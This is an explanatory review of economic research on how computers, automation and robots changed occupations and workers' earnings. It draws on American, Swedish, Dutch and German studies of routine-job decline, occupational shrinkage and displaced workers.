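The averages don't show that sales and office jobs kept growing through the 1980s and began to fall only in the 1990s. All routine jobs together employed 36.1 per cent of this population at their peak and 27.0 per cent at the end of 2012, a drop of a quarter. The groups are crude, since carpenters and all salespeople count as routine workers.

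Jaimovich and Siu found that essentially all the losses of routine jobs came during economic downturns. A firm may put off reorganising while business is good, then not refill the posts it cuts in a slump. This timing makes it harder to tell why a particular worker lost a job, since a clerk dismissed in 2009 might have been displaced by software, the slump or both.

Polarisation describes occupations, not people's pay. A column published by RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, reports that 86 per cent of the growth in the variance of American hourly wages between 1973 and 2018 occurred within detailed occupations. The share of workers in the lowest-paid occupations who earned low wages also fell sharply over 50 years. Low-wage occupations could therefore expand while workers moved up the pay scale.

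Deming and colleagues found that the pattern also did not last, because low-paid service jobs stopped gaining share in the 2010s. They report that the share of employment in science, technology and engineering jobs has risen by more than half since 2010, while retail sales jobs have fallen by about a quarter in a decade.

### Do occupations that use computers lose jobs?

Occupations with more computer use added jobs faster between 1980 and 2013. They should have shrunk if computers destroy the jobs of the people whose work they automate. Bessen compared 317 occupations that the census had recorded consistently over the period, using surveys that asked workers whether they used a computer on the job. On average, 42 per cent did. An occupation with that level of use grew about 1.1 percentage points a year faster than one with no computers, or 1.7 points faster after Bessen allowed for how easily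 employers could move the work abroad. The 1.7-point difference is large, since the average occupation grew by only 1.2 per cent a year.

But one occupation's computers may take work from another. Bessen therefore estimated a fuller equation, in which each occupation's growth within an industry also depends on how much everyone else there uses computers:

yearly growth = α × computer use in the occupation + β × average computer use in the industry + other influences

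The first coefficient, α, is positive if firms give more work to an occupation when its members become more productive. The second, β, is negative if firms take that work from colleagues in other occupations faster than cheaper products bring in new business. Bessen found that α was positive and β was negative. With the two effects combined, average computer use was associated with employment growth of only 0.45 per cent a year.

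The figures 1.7 and 0.45 come from different equations, so the difference between them does not measure the work taken from other occupations. In one of Bessen's checks on the fuller equation, α was about 2.4 and β about −0.9. With those values, an occupation where 42 per cent of workers used computers would have a direct gain of about 1 per cent a year, and other people's computer use would offset roughly half of it.

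Low-paid workers bore most of the losses. In the best-paid quarter of occupations, 70 per cent of workers used computers, compared with 17 per cent in the worst-paid quarter. Low-paid workers therefore gained little from the first effect and lost a good deal from the second. Computer use was associated with a net loss of 0.43 per cent of their jobs a year, or about 13 per cent over 33 years.

### Designers in place of typesetters

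Typesetting illustrates the second coefficient. When graphic designers began to lay out pages on computers, demand rose for designers and fell for the typesetters who had done that work. If a publisher went from 10 designers and 20 typesetters to 20 designers and 11 typesetters, its total employment would rise from 30 to 31, a small gain like the average one Bessen found, but nine typesetting jobs would be lost. Bessen calls this a "substantial reallocation of jobs" and stresses that workers need new skills to move between occupations.

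Bessen's theory gives a reason to expect few typesetters to make the transition. Learning a new technology costs each worker about the same, but more skilled workers gain more from it. As they learn it, their output drives down the price of the service, and less skilled people stop entering the occupation because the training no longer pays. Less skilled workers already in the occupation have paid for that training and may do best to keep working the old way, so new technology can change who enters an occupation long before it drives anyone out.

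The proportion of workers with at least four years of college grew faster where computer use was high, even in occupations where fewer than a tenth of jobs required a degree. Pay tended to rise along with that proportion, which suggests that employers wanted the extra skill and weren't just hiring graduates who couldn't find better jobs.

Bessen found that, of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census, only elevator operators disappeared largely through automation. This finding has almost no bearing on how many people lost their jobs, because it counts an occupation as surviving if anyone still works in it. Telephone operators and typesetters both count as survivors for this reason. The finding also doesn't count telegraph operators as lost to automation, because their occupation disappeared when customers switched to other technologies.

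### Why the association may not be causal

Bessen acknowledges that the analysis is "not strictly causal". Employers may have given computers to occupations that were going to grow anyway. Bessen found that computer use in one decade predicted job growth in the next, while growth did not predict later computer use, which makes simple reverse causation unlikely. But a third factor, such as rising demand for health care or legal advice, could have led firms first to give professionals computers and then to hire more of them.

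The small net gain also depends on which other factors Bessen allowed for. It was statistically significant when he allowed for the risk of offshoring, but indistinguishable from zero when he did not. The main estimates moved back towards that result when he also allowed for differences between major industries. It is therefore safer to conclude that there was no large net loss of jobs than that there was a gain of 0.45 per cent.

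Computer use is also an imperfect measure of automation. It had a correlation of 0.45 with experts' ratings of how automated each occupation is. Bessen argues that whoever ends up doing an automated task must be using a computer. That is true of the designer but not of the typesetter, whose work was also automated and whose loss enters the equation only through the industry average.

This difference in measurement helps to reconcile Bessen with Autor and colleagues. Bessen found that routine occupations were hardly more likely than others to use computers, and concluded that something other than computer automation was mainly responsible for their decline. Employers have more to gain from automating an accountant's arithmetic than a file clerk's, because the accountant's time costs more. But if the accountant then no longer needs the clerk, the accountant's computer has eliminated a routine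 job. Bessen would count the clerk's loss as a substitution effect, and Autor and colleagues would count it as a decline in routine work. Offshoring and the subcontracting of office work probably explain part of the decline as well, but neither study shows how much.

### Where the routine workers went

Cortes (2016), in *Where Have the Middle-Wage Workers Gone*, tracked individual workers rather than jobs. He followed them from 1976 to 2007 and recorded who left routine jobs, where they went and what they earned. His data came from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which has interviewed the same American families repeatedly since the 1960s.

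The difficulty is that people who change occupation differ from those who don't. Cortes dealt with it by splitting each wage into parts:

log wage = what the occupation paid that year + the worker's fixed ability in that occupation + temporary influences

Because the same person appears in several years, researchers can estimate the middle term for each worker and use it to rank the workers in each occupation. The first term then shows how the occupation's pay changed for a worker of a given ability.

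Among workers in routine jobs, the ablest were the most likely to move up into managerial and professional work, and the least able were the most likely to move down into service work. An earlier draft, *Where Have the Routine Workers Gone* (2012), compares the wage growth of workers who left routine jobs with that of workers who stayed.

| Move out of a routine job | After two years | After ten years |
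|---|---|---|
| To managerial or professional work | 6 to 12% higher | 14 to 16% higher |
| To service work | about 14% lower | 5 to 12% higher |

If a routine worker's pay stayed at $20 an hour, someone who moved down to a service job would be earning about $17.20 after two years but between $21 and $22.40 after ten. This reversal reflects changes in the pay of those who stayed as well as those who moved. Between 1976 and the mid-2000s, pay in routine occupations fell by 17 per cent relative to service work, while managerial and professional pay rose by 25 per cent relative to service work. Routine pay therefore fell by about a third relative to managerial and professional pay.

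The comparison probably makes the movers' outcomes look better than they were. It leaves out men who lost a factory job and never worked again, because they have no later wage to compare. The method also assumes that workers' underlying skills do not change and that temporary changes in pay do not influence who switches, although a bad year is a common reason to leave. The wage results are for men, according to Cortes's later review, *The Individual-Level Patterns Underlying the Decline of Routine Jobs* (2019), although about two-thirds of sales and office workers were women.

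Women in office work may have done better than men in factories. In *The who and how of disappearing routine jobs* (2014), Cortes, Jaimovich and colleagues report that routine cognitive workers, many of them educated women, benefited from the change by moving into better occupations. This is the best American evidence that technology moves workers into better jobs. But it applies to the better-educated part of the routine workforce, and women's prospects were improving over these decades for reasons that had little to do with computers.

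### Fewer people in or more people out?

Cortes shows who moved, but not how much those moves contributed to the decline in routine jobs. Cortes and colleagues used their monthly flows to estimate this. They calculated how many routine jobs there would have been if one rate of movement had stayed at its level from before the decline while every other rate changed as it actually did. They took the earlier level from the late 1970s for factory and similar jobs, and from the 1980s for sales and office jobs.

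| If this rate had not changed | Part of the decline avoided by early 2007 | Part avoided by the end of 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed people finding routine jobs | 17% | 37% |
| People outside the labour force taking routine jobs | 5% | 29% |
| Routine workers leaving the labour force | 12% | 0% |
| All three together | 34% | 64% |

By 2012, the decline in routine jobs was due far more to people not getting into them than to workers leaving them. Changes in the rate at which routine workers became unemployed made essentially no difference. Young people's behaviour contributed most to the decline. Population ageing and better schooling explained at most 30 per cent of the fall in routine manual work and less than 10 per cent of the fall in routine cognitive work.

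"People not getting in" includes routine workers who had lost a job and could not get another like it, not just young people choosing other careers. These unemployed workers account for about half of the effect in the first row. In the late 1970s, 23.1 per cent of unemployed routine manual workers found another routine manual job each month. After the recession of 2007 to 2009, only 13.9 per cent did. If everyone had faced those odds and had no other way out of unemployment, 21 per cent would still have been looking after six months in the earlier period and 41 per cent in the later one. Displacement can therefore get worse without dismissals becoming more common, if workers who lose their jobs find it harder to get similar ones.

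Much of this happened after 2007. In the three expansions between 1982 and 2007, the monthly chance of returning was only 1.0 to 2.3 percentage points lower than in the late 1970s. It then fell sharply for every kind of worker, and most for routine workers. The economy was still weak in 2012, so that year's figures reflect a deep recession as well as technology, and the 2007 column is the better guide to the long-run trend. In that column, outflows from the labour force account for a noticeable part of the decline, and two-thirds of the decline remains unexplained.

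Some of the unexplained part must consist of people who moved directly from a routine job to a non-routine one. Cortes and colleagues left these moves out of the calculation because the survey recorded them badly before 1994. Until then, interviewers asked about occupation again each month, and a slightly different description of the same job could look like a change of occupation. The calculation therefore omits the moves most relevant to whether workers got better jobs.

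### Ageing occupations and new kinds of work

When an occupation shrinks because employers hire fewer newcomers, the average age of its workers rises. For example, if its workers are spread evenly between the ages of 25 and 65 and employers stop hiring for ten years, a quarter of them retire and the average age of its workers rises from 45 to 50, without any dismissals. In *This Job Is "Getting Old"* (2009), David Autor and David Dorn found that shrinking occupations did age, while growing ones became younger. The high average age of today's bookkeeping clerks fits this pattern.

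They then compared local labour markets between 1980 and 2005. In places that had specialised in middle-skill jobs, growth in low-paid work offset almost all the middle-skill jobs that people without a degree lost. Graduates gained jobs in both low-paid and high-paid work. As Cortes points out, this evidence is about places and groups, so it does not show whether the people who lost middle-skill jobs were the ones who took the new jobs. It does suggest that for people without a degree, the alternative to a routine job was more often a lower-paid job than a higher-paid one.

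The kinds of new work the economy creates have also changed. *New Frontiers* (2024), by Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller, uses eight decades of census job titles to date when new specialities appeared. About 60 per cent of workers in 2018 had jobs that did not exist as separate titles in 1940. Until 1980 many of the new titles were in middle-paid factory and clerical occupations, but since then they have been mostly in highly paid professional work and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. A clerk whose job disappeared in 1955 had a fair chance of finding new work that required similar schooling, whereas by 1995 much of the new work required a degree and the rest often paid less.

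### Movers and newcomers

No American study reviewed here divides the growth of skilled jobs between workers who moved up into them and people who started in them, but the education figures from Cortes and colleagues allow a rough division. Managerial and professional jobs grew from 18.1 per cent of the population aged 16 to 75 in 1976–1989 to 22.7 per cent in 1990–2012, a gain of 4.6 points. Graduates' share of these jobs rose from 52 to 60 per cent. Graduates in such jobs therefore rose from 9.4 to 13.5 per cent of the population, which accounts for nine-tenths of the gain.

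Graduates grew from 16 to 24 per cent of the population, but they were no more likely than before to hold a managerial or professional job. About 58 per cent of them had one in the first period and about 57 per cent in the second. Among everyone else, the proportion in such jobs rose from 10.4 to 12.0 per cent. By the earlier formula, applied to these two groups, a better-educated population accounts for 3.5 of the 4.6 points, or about three-quarters, and changes in what people with a given education did account for the rest.

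Most people finish their degrees before their careers begin or soon after, so the three-quarters mainly reflects better-educated generations replacing older ones. But the calculation also counts some movers as newcomers, such as a clerk who earned a degree at night school or a graduate who started in sales and became a manager at 40. Conversely, some of the remaining quarter must be young people without degrees who went straight into better jobs than their parents had. The split also doesn't show what caused the growth, because employers' demand for skill may have led more people to go to college.

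Even allowing generously for those errors, most of the upward shift probably came from new and better-educated cohorts, and less of it from incumbents who moved up. Cortes's evidence suggests that those incumbents were the most able of the routine workers, so their success is a poor guide to what the others could have achieved by trying.

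## Swedish workers whose occupations shrank, 1985 to 2013

Cortes's wage comparison left out American men who never worked again after losing a routine job. Swedish official records include people who stop working, because they cover every resident of working age and show a year without work as zero earnings. Edin, Evans and colleagues (2023), in *Individual consequences of occupational decline*, used these records to follow people employed in 1985 until 2013. People whose occupations later shrank sharply earned 2 to 5 per cent less over the period than similar people in other occupations. Those who had been in the lowest-paid third of their occupation lost 8 to 11 per cent.

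### Finding the shrinking occupations

*Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022, accepted manuscript) uses American data to identify shrinking occupations. It compares the 1986–87 and 2018–19 editions of the *Occupational Outlook Handbook*, a careers guide from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and classes an occupation as declining if its employment had fallen by more than 25 per cent.

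The researchers had to account for changes in the handbook's categories. In 1984 the United States had 12,000 metal pourers and casters. By 2016 the handbook had merged them with 16 other occupations into a group of about 1.04 million machine workers. Comparing those two figures would show the occupation growing more than 85-fold. The researchers instead compared the 2016 group with the 1984 total for all 17 occupations, 1.46 million workers, and recorded a fall of 29 per cent.

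They then matched the American occupations to the roughly 1,400 occupations in the Swedish census of 1985, and found counterparts for the occupations of 91 per cent of Swedish workers. About 13 per cent worked in occupations that later declined, including typists, office telephone operators, seamstresses and machine fitters. For 8 per cent, the handbooks linked the decline to technology.

The study uses American rather than Swedish headcounts to measure occupational decline. From 1996, the available Swedish records used only 172 categories, too few to separate typists, whose numbers collapsed, from secretaries, whose numbers grew. Swedish headcounts, unlike American ones, also depend partly on the choices of the workers in the study. If Swedish typists left for better-paid work, their occupation would shrink and their earnings would rise, making decline look harmless.

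### Comparing similar workers

Most of the results concern 877,324 people aged 25 to 36 in 1985, who were old enough to have settled on an occupation and too young to reach 65 before the records end in 2013. Those in declining occupations were more often men, and 61 per cent worked in manufacturing, compared with 23 per cent of the others. They had less schooling but earned about the same. Edin and colleagues allowed for such differences with this equation:

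career outcome = β × (in a declining occupation in 1985) + personal characteristics + characteristics of the occupation + error

The personal characteristics are sex, age, education, county and earnings in 1985. The fullest version also accounts for how pay normally rises with age in each occupation, the occupation's past growth, the growth that American forecasters expected in 1986, and the broad type of occupation and industry. It therefore compares people whose work was similar and had similar prospects.

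The researchers left ability and family background out of the equation and used them to check whether it compared similar workers. Men in declining occupations had scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower than other men on the cognitive tests that the Swedish army gave to conscripts. This gap almost disappeared after the researchers controlled for personal characteristics, as did the gaps in parents' schooling and earnings. A smaller gap remained in scores for traits such as coping with stress, but it also nearly disappeared in the version of the equation with the most controls.

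### Modest losses on average

The table compares workers in declining occupations with the others.

| Difference by 2013 | Allowing for personal characteristics | Fullest version |
|---|---|---|
| Employment in the occupation | 33% lower | 20% lower |
| Total earnings since 1985 | 5% lower | 2% lower |
| Time in work since 1985 | 6 months less | 2 months less |
| Chance of still being in the same occupation | 11 points lower | 4.5 points lower |

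A 5 per cent loss over 28 years equals about 17 months' average pay, and a 2 per cent loss equals about seven months' pay. The losses built up gradually and were worst during the recessions of the early 1990s and late 2000s. American routine jobs also disappeared mainly in downturns.

The 5 per cent figure may be slightly too high, because some of the gap appears immediately after 1985, before the occupations had shrunk much. In the fullest version, no loss appears for the first five to ten years. But that version also compares occupations whose employment growth differed less, as the first row of the table shows, so one would expect a smaller loss.

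Occupational decline probably reduced workers' average earnings modestly, but the loss could have exceeded 5 per cent. Edin and colleagues conclude that it was "no more than" 2 to 5 per cent, which is too firm because the 95 per cent confidence interval around the higher estimate runs from about 1.6 to 8.4 per cent. When they compared workers only with others who had the same employer in 1985, the two estimates rose to about 2.4 and 7 per cent.

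These estimates cover declines from any cause, including changes in trade and consumer demand. When the researchers counted only declines that the handbooks linked to technology, the losses were similar, at about 4.4 and 1.5 per cent. They also listed occupations in which they knew of a machine that could do nearly all the work, whether or not employment had fallen. Workers in those occupations lost 5 to 7 per cent. A second list, based on web searches for each job title with the words "replaced by", gave an imprecise estimate of a 1 to 3 per cent loss.

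### Leaving the occupation, and leaving work

Most workers changed occupation between 1985 and 2013, whether or not theirs was shrinking, and only 29 per cent of the whole group were in the same occupation in both years. Before any adjustment, workers who started in a declining occupation were about half as likely as the others to be in the same one in 2013.

For each 10 per cent fall in an occupation's employment relative to others, its workers lost about 1 per cent of their career earnings, but their chance of still being in that occupation in 2013 fell much more, by 7 to 9.5 per cent. Those counted as leaving include people who had no job in 2013. Among those still employed that year, people who had left a declining occupation had done no better, as far as the data can show, than those who stayed.

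Unemployment accounts for about a third of the working time that people in declining occupations lost. From 1992, when the employment service's records begin, they spent 18 to 52 more days unemployed than similar workers, depending on the version of the equation. State retraining courses took up another 5 to 11 days, just under a tenth of the lost time. The rest is unexplained, but Edin and colleagues suggest it may include private courses, looking for work without claiming benefits, and time outside the labour force.

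People aged 37 to 48 in 1985 whose occupations shrank lost four to eight months of work, about half of it because they retired earlier, by between seven weeks and four months on average. A simple count of retirements would not have shown this loss, as in the example of the bookkeepers who stopped at 60. However, the researchers counted people as retired if they had unbroken years of zero earnings up to the age of 64, which includes some who had given up looking for a job. Decline affected people aged 49 to 60 in 1985 less, probably because most of them stopped work before much of it had happened.

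### Who lost most within each occupation

Losses varied widely between workers in the same declining occupation. Edin and colleagues ranked workers by their 1985 earnings relative to others in their occupation. The lowest-paid third lost 8 to 11 per cent of their later earnings, or two to three years' pay, and 1.2 to 1.4 years of work. The middle third lost roughly 1.5 to 5 per cent of average earnings, and the top third lost about 1 per cent or came out slightly ahead.

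Low earners might, for example, be younger than their colleagues or more often women, so the researchers ranked people again after adjusting for sex, age and county. The pattern of losses remained. They could not adjust for hours worked, which the records lack, so some people in the lowest-paid third may have earned less because they worked part-time, not because they were less capable.

### Why the best typists might be expected to lose most

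The ranking result is the opposite of what a standard economic model of how people choose occupations predicts. In the paper's example, people choose between typing and cashier work. Each person has an ability between 0 and 1 at each job, and ability at one is unrelated to ability at the other. Pay, measured in logarithms, is the going rate for the job plus the person's ability at it. The two rates are equal at first, so people choose the job they are better at. The rate for typing then falls by 0.5.

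A weak typist with a typing ability of 0.2 must have an ability below 0.2 as a cashier, since otherwise they would have become a cashier. If changing jobs costs nothing, all the weak typists become cashiers. Their average ability as cashiers is 0.1, so they lose 0.1 on average, or about 10 per cent of their pay.

The best typists, with an ability of 1, could have any ability as cashiers. Half of them have a cashier ability above 0.5 and switch, losing 0.25 on average. The other half are better off staying and lose the full 0.5. Their average loss is therefore 0.375, nearly four times that of the weak typists, because few people are outstanding at both jobs.

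The researchers then add obstacles to changing jobs to their model. The table shows the results of their formulas for these two groups of typists, using the values from their illustration and, in the last row, an assumed one-in-five chance of dismissal.

| Assumption | Average loss, weak typists | Average loss, best typists |
|---|---|---|
| Switching is free | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Switching costs everyone 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
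| Switching costs less for better cashiers | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| The same, and one typist in five is dismissed | 0.60 | 0.44 |

A moving cost that is the same for everyone narrows the gap, but the best typists still lose most. The weakest typists lose most when the cost is 1 minus the person's ability as a cashier. The assumption is that a capable cashier finds work quickly, while a poor one may search for months. Weak typists are always weak cashiers too, so moving would cost them at least 0.8, and they all stay and take the full cut. A quarter of the best typists are good enough cashiers to gain by moving.

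Dismissals widen the gap further. A weak typist who loses a job takes a long time to find another of either kind, while the best typist finds one at once. Dismissals also produce a U-shaped pattern of departures, with weak workers forced out and strong ones leaving by choice. The Swedish data show some sign of this. In declining occupations, the lowest-paid and highest-paid thirds of workers were each about 3 to 5 percentage points less likely to stay than the middle third. But the figure for the highest-paid third is imprecise, and adjusting the pay ranking for sex, age and county made the U-shape much less clear.

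Edin and colleagues present the last version of their model as the best fit, and it is a reasonable account of why the lowest-paid workers lost most. It is less convincing as proof that switching costs caused those larger losses, because they added the obstacles knowing that the simpler model contradicted their results, and they did not measure the costs directly. Their model assumes that every typist is equally likely to be dismissed. If employers dismissed their least productive typists first, the lowest-paid could lose most even if changing occupation cost everyone the same.

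### Relative and absolute losses

The equation measures a gap between two groups of workers, both of which lived through the same technological change. It doesn't directly show how much typists would have earned if nobody had invented the word processor. The gap has two parts:

measured gap = loss to workers in declining occupations + gain to workers elsewhere

If the gap is 5 per cent and technology raised other people's pay by 3 per cent, the typists earned only 2 per cent less than they would have earned without the technology. If other people gained nothing, the typists lost the full 5 per cent. The researchers therefore describe their estimates as an upper bound on the absolute loss, provided that workers in other occupations did not lose on average. But if typists crowded into other jobs and reduced pay there by 2 per cent, their own loss would be 7 per cent, which exceeds the 5 per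 cent upper bound.

To support the assumption, the researchers divided Swedish workers into 30 groups by age, sex and education. Average real earnings rose by at least 1.2 per cent a year in every group between 1985 and 2013. This makes large losses elsewhere less likely but can't rule them out, because pay might have risen faster without an influx of displaced workers. The groups are also too broad to show what happened in the jobs that typists moved into.

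A more direct test dropped every group of related occupations in which some had declined and others had not, since displaced workers would most naturally have moved between those. The estimated losses rose to between 3 and 6 per cent. The 2019 working paper, also called *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2019), had presented this test as a guard against understating the losses. Crowding could explain the increase, but so could steeper declines in the remaining occupations, where decline reduced the chance of staying by about twice as much as in the full sample. The estimates are also imprecise.

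The assumption would have to be badly wrong for the true loss among workers in declining occupations to be 6 per cent instead of 5. These were only about 13 per cent of workers, and the other 87 per cent would have to have lost 1 per cent each. Since the two groups had similar pay, the workers in other occupations would then have lost more in total than those whose occupations were shrinking. That could happen if the gains from technology went almost entirely to the owners of firms, but it is hard to reconcile with rising pay in all 30 groups.

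This reasoning applies better to the 5 per cent estimate than to the 2 per cent one. The 5 per cent estimate compares typists with similar people throughout the economy. The 2 per cent estimate, from the fullest version of the equation, compares them mainly with people in related work, where competition from typists for jobs would be greatest. If typists lost 5 per cent and secretaries lost 3 per cent because typists were competing for their jobs, the estimated gap would be only 2 per cent, so the lower estimate may understate the loss to typists.

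### Sweden's institutions and the American evidence

Sweden spends heavily on helping unemployed workers, and its unions have generally accepted new technology, expecting the state to help those who lost their jobs. Edin and colleagues cite evidence that Swedish retraining raises earnings and accept that it may have reduced the losses. But retraining alone can't have reduced them much, because occupational decline led only 1 to 4 more workers in every 100 to take a state course at any time after 1992. Even if a course raised each of these workers' career earnings by a tenth, the whole group's average would rise by less than half a per cent. Other Swedish institutions may have mattered more, but the study cannot separate their effects. Unemployment benefit does not make the measured losses look smaller, because the researchers counted only pay from work, before tax.

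In their 2019 paper, Edin and colleagues repeated the analysis with a survey that has followed a group of young Americans since 1979. Their best estimates of the earnings loss were close to zero, but the sample was about a hundredth the size of the Swedish one, its members were younger and less settled in their occupations, and they reported their own earnings. The researchers could rule out an average loss of 7 per cent or more, but not one of 5 per cent. The results give no sign that Americans fared worse than Swedes on average, but they are too imprecise to show that Americans fared as well. They also show no clear difference between low and high earners, which the researchers attribute to the small sample.

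### Slow decline

The decline was also slow. Employment in declining occupations fell behind employment in other occupations by about 0.8 to 1.4 per cent a year, whereas a telephone exchange could switch to dial overnight. Workers had time to leave when a good job came up, and the average loss was generally smaller than those other researchers have found after mass layoffs. Edin and colleagues warn that occupations might shrink much faster if machine learning improves rapidly, and that other jobs might become scarcer at the same time. They add that the declines they studied largely spared the most skilled occupations, whose workers may have more to lose because they have invested heavily in specialised training.

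When the researchers raised the threshold for a declining occupation from a 25 per cent fall to a 50 per cent fall, the estimated drop in workers' chance of staying in their occupation grew from 11 to 18 percentage points. The estimated earnings loss was no larger, at about 3.6 per cent. This suggests that workers could leave even severely declining occupations without losing much more. The evidence is limited, because it covers only declines that took three decades and because the comparison group in this test included occupations that had shrunk by 25 to 50 per cent.

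### What the averages can hide

An average loss of 5 per cent could mean that every worker lost 5 per cent, or that one in 20 lost everything and the rest lost nothing. Dividing workers into thirds by pay only partly resolves this, since the 11 per cent average loss among the lowest-paid third could mean that one in nine never earned again and the rest lost nothing. The truth surely lies between these extremes, but the published results don't show how losses varied within each third.

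Official unemployment records would also miss most of the lost working time in the worst cases. Among the lowest-paid third, registered unemployment and state retraining together account for only 22 per cent of it, and the rest does not appear in the employment service's records.

The main results are also limited to people who were at least 25 and employed in 1985. They don't show what happened to Swedes who left school a few years later and would once have become typists.

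## Workers whose employers automated or laid them off

The Swedish workers in shrinking occupations had years to find other work, and on average they lost only 2 to 5 per cent of their earnings. A worker whose employer closes a factory or installs a machine may have only weeks. In studies that followed such workers, average losses range from almost nothing to a quarter of their pay every year. Much of this variation depends on whether the studies covered everyone at the firms or only the people who lost their jobs.

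### The cost of a mass layoff

The usual benchmark is *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan. They used official records from Pennsylvania to follow people who left an employer after at least six years, while the firm was shrinking sharply. Compared with similar workers who kept their jobs, these people lost the equivalent of about 25 per cent of their earlier earnings each year over the long term. Even those who found work at similar firms lost a good deal, so part of their earlier pay had probably depended on knowledge specific to their old workplace.

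This comparison may somewhat overstate the losses. It uses only workers who kept their jobs throughout the period, but some of the laid-off workers would have lost or left theirs later anyway. Many of the layoffs also came in the recession of the early 1980s, when Pennsylvania's heavy industry was in deep trouble.

Steven Davis and Till von Wachter's *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011) gives a newer estimate, based on national Social Security records. It covers men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs after at least three years with their employer. Their lost earnings over the next 20 years, with later years given less weight, added up to 1.4 years of their earlier pay if national unemployment was below 6 per cent at the time of the layoff, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 per cent.

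Neither study measures how much technology contributed to the losses. *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (Braxton and Taska, 2023) estimates that technological change accounts for 45 per cent of the fall in earnings after job loss. It measures technological change in each occupation using the skill requirements listed in nearly all American online job advertisements.

Suppose a bookkeeper who earns $1,000 a week loses a job because the employer goes bankrupt. Other firms are hiring bookkeepers, but they want people who know software this bookkeeper has never used. The bookkeeper takes a clerical job that uses the old skills but pays $800 a week. On Braxton and Taska's average, technological change would account for $90 of the $200 loss, because the software made it harder to get a similar job even though it didn't cause the layoff. Braxton and Taska report that their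 results come from workers who left the occupations most exposed to technological change.

An employer may dismiss people because of a slump, and technology may then determine how much they lose, so the 45 per cent is not the share of layoffs that technology caused. The result fits the earlier finding by Cortes and colleagues that unemployed routine workers became less likely to find another routine job. But the result depends on treating new skill requirements as a sign of new technology, and employers may also ask for more skills because a slump has given them plenty of applicants.

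### Dutch firms that suddenly spent more on automation

Automation is often harder to date than a layoff. *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2020) dates it using the accounts of Dutch firms, which report what they pay outside specialists for automation such as self-service checkouts, warehouse systems and automated customer service. The paper identifies jumps in this spending, meaning years when its share of a firm's costs was at least three times the usual level, and treats each firm's largest jump as its *automation event*. Of the 35,567 firms in the data, 29 per cent had at least one jump between 2000 and 2016.

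Firms with an automation event added jobs about 2 percentage points a year faster than other firms, so a simple comparison between the two would make automation look harmless. Yet *Firm-Level Automation* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2020) shows that their job growth slowed markedly around the event itself. To find the effect on workers, the researchers compared people at firms that automated between 2003 and 2011 with people at firms that automated at least five years later. Everyone in the comparison had been with their employer for at least three years. The researchers also matched the two groups by industry, calendar year and earlier income, which left about 100,000 workers at automating firms and 918,000 at firms that automated later. The effect in any year is the difference between two changes:

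effect = (change since the year before the event at automating firms) − (change over the same years at firms that automated later)

Automation made long-serving workers more likely to leave. In the fifth year, counting the year of automation as the first, 12.5 per cent of those still at automating firms left, compared with 8.8 per cent at the other firms. Over the five years, workers at automating firms spent about 13 more days without work than workers at the other firms, who averaged 82 days.

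Workers at firms that automated lost 1 per cent of their income in the year of automation and 3 per cent by the fifth year. Over the five years, the losses totalled 10 per cent of one year's pay, or about €4,000, of which state benefits replaced only about €600. An early draft by Bessen, Goos and colleagues, *Automatic Reaction*, put the total at 8 per cent, and the published version, *What happens to workers at firms that automate?* (2025), puts it at 9 per cent.

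Bessen and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to days without work, because they found no strong evidence that daily pay fell. But their averages for annual and daily pay imply a working year of about 261 days, so 13 days are worth only 5 per cent of a year's pay, or half the loss. An average fall of just 1 per cent in daily pay would explain the other half, and the researchers might not have been able to detect such a small fall. They had no record of hours, so shorter working days could also have contributed.

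The average also doesn't show how unevenly the lost time may have been spread among workers. If the extra risk of leaving grew steadily until the fifth year, automation would have led about eight more of every 100 workers to leave by then. If those eight accounted for all the extra days without work, each would have spent between seven and eight months out of a job. The study doesn't show how many of them resigned and how many were dismissed.

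### Who lost most at the Dutch firms

Workers aged 50 and over lost about 3 per cent of their pay a year, compared with about 1.3 per cent for those in their forties and 1.9 per cent for those in their thirties. These differences are only suggestive, because the estimates for the age groups overlap. Older workers were no more likely than younger ones to leave an automating firm, but those who left spent longer without work. By the fifth year, automation had raised the share of all workers in early retirement by 0.3 percentage points, from about 1.7 per cent, and the increase came entirely from the oldest group. Similarly, after the switch to dial, the main harm to telephone operators aged 26 and over was that they stopped working.

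People who had joined the firm less than three years before the event had no measurable loss. They may have adapted more easily because they had less invested in the old way of working, but the firm may also have hired some of them with the new technology in mind. Losses were nearly 4 per cent a year at firms with fewer than 20 employees and about 1 per cent at firms with at least 500. The largest firms had the biggest increase in departures, so the people who left them probably found other work more easily.

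Bessen and colleagues found no comparable losses after firms made unusually large investments in computers. Office computing may still have harmed workers. The figures cover hardware but not software, and by the 2000s a firm that suddenly bought many computers may just have been replacing old ones. Workers in jobs vulnerable to computers might also have lost those jobs in the 1980s or 1990s, before the data begin.

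The Dutch estimates have the advantage of measuring automation at the worker's own firm, but they exclude firms that closed during the years studied and people who lost work because a competitor automated. Bessen and colleagues had no information on occupations, so they can't show whether cashiers or accountants left after a shop installed self-service checkouts.

### German factories and industrial robots

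In Germany, robots seem to have kept many existing workers at their plants for longer. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, studied 402 local labour markets from 1994 to 2014. They had no count of the robots in each area, so they predicted the increase from the industries there:

predicted robots per 1,000 workers = Σ (industry's share of local jobs × robots added nationally per 1,000 of its workers)

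If a fifth of a town's jobs were in an industry that added 100 robots per 1,000 workers, it would contribute 20 robots per 1,000 workers to the town's total. The average area gained 4.6 robots per 1,000 workers, and the largest increases were in car-making towns. German industries might have bought robots because of their own booms or labour shortages, so the researchers based their estimates on the part of the pattern that also appeared in seven other European countries.

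Their best estimate is that each robot eliminated 1.7 manufacturing jobs and created 2.0 jobs elsewhere, mostly at firms that provide services such as cleaning, security and computing to other businesses. Even with the smaller of their two margins of error, the effect on total employment could be anything from a loss of about 1.9 jobs per robot to a gain of about 2.5.

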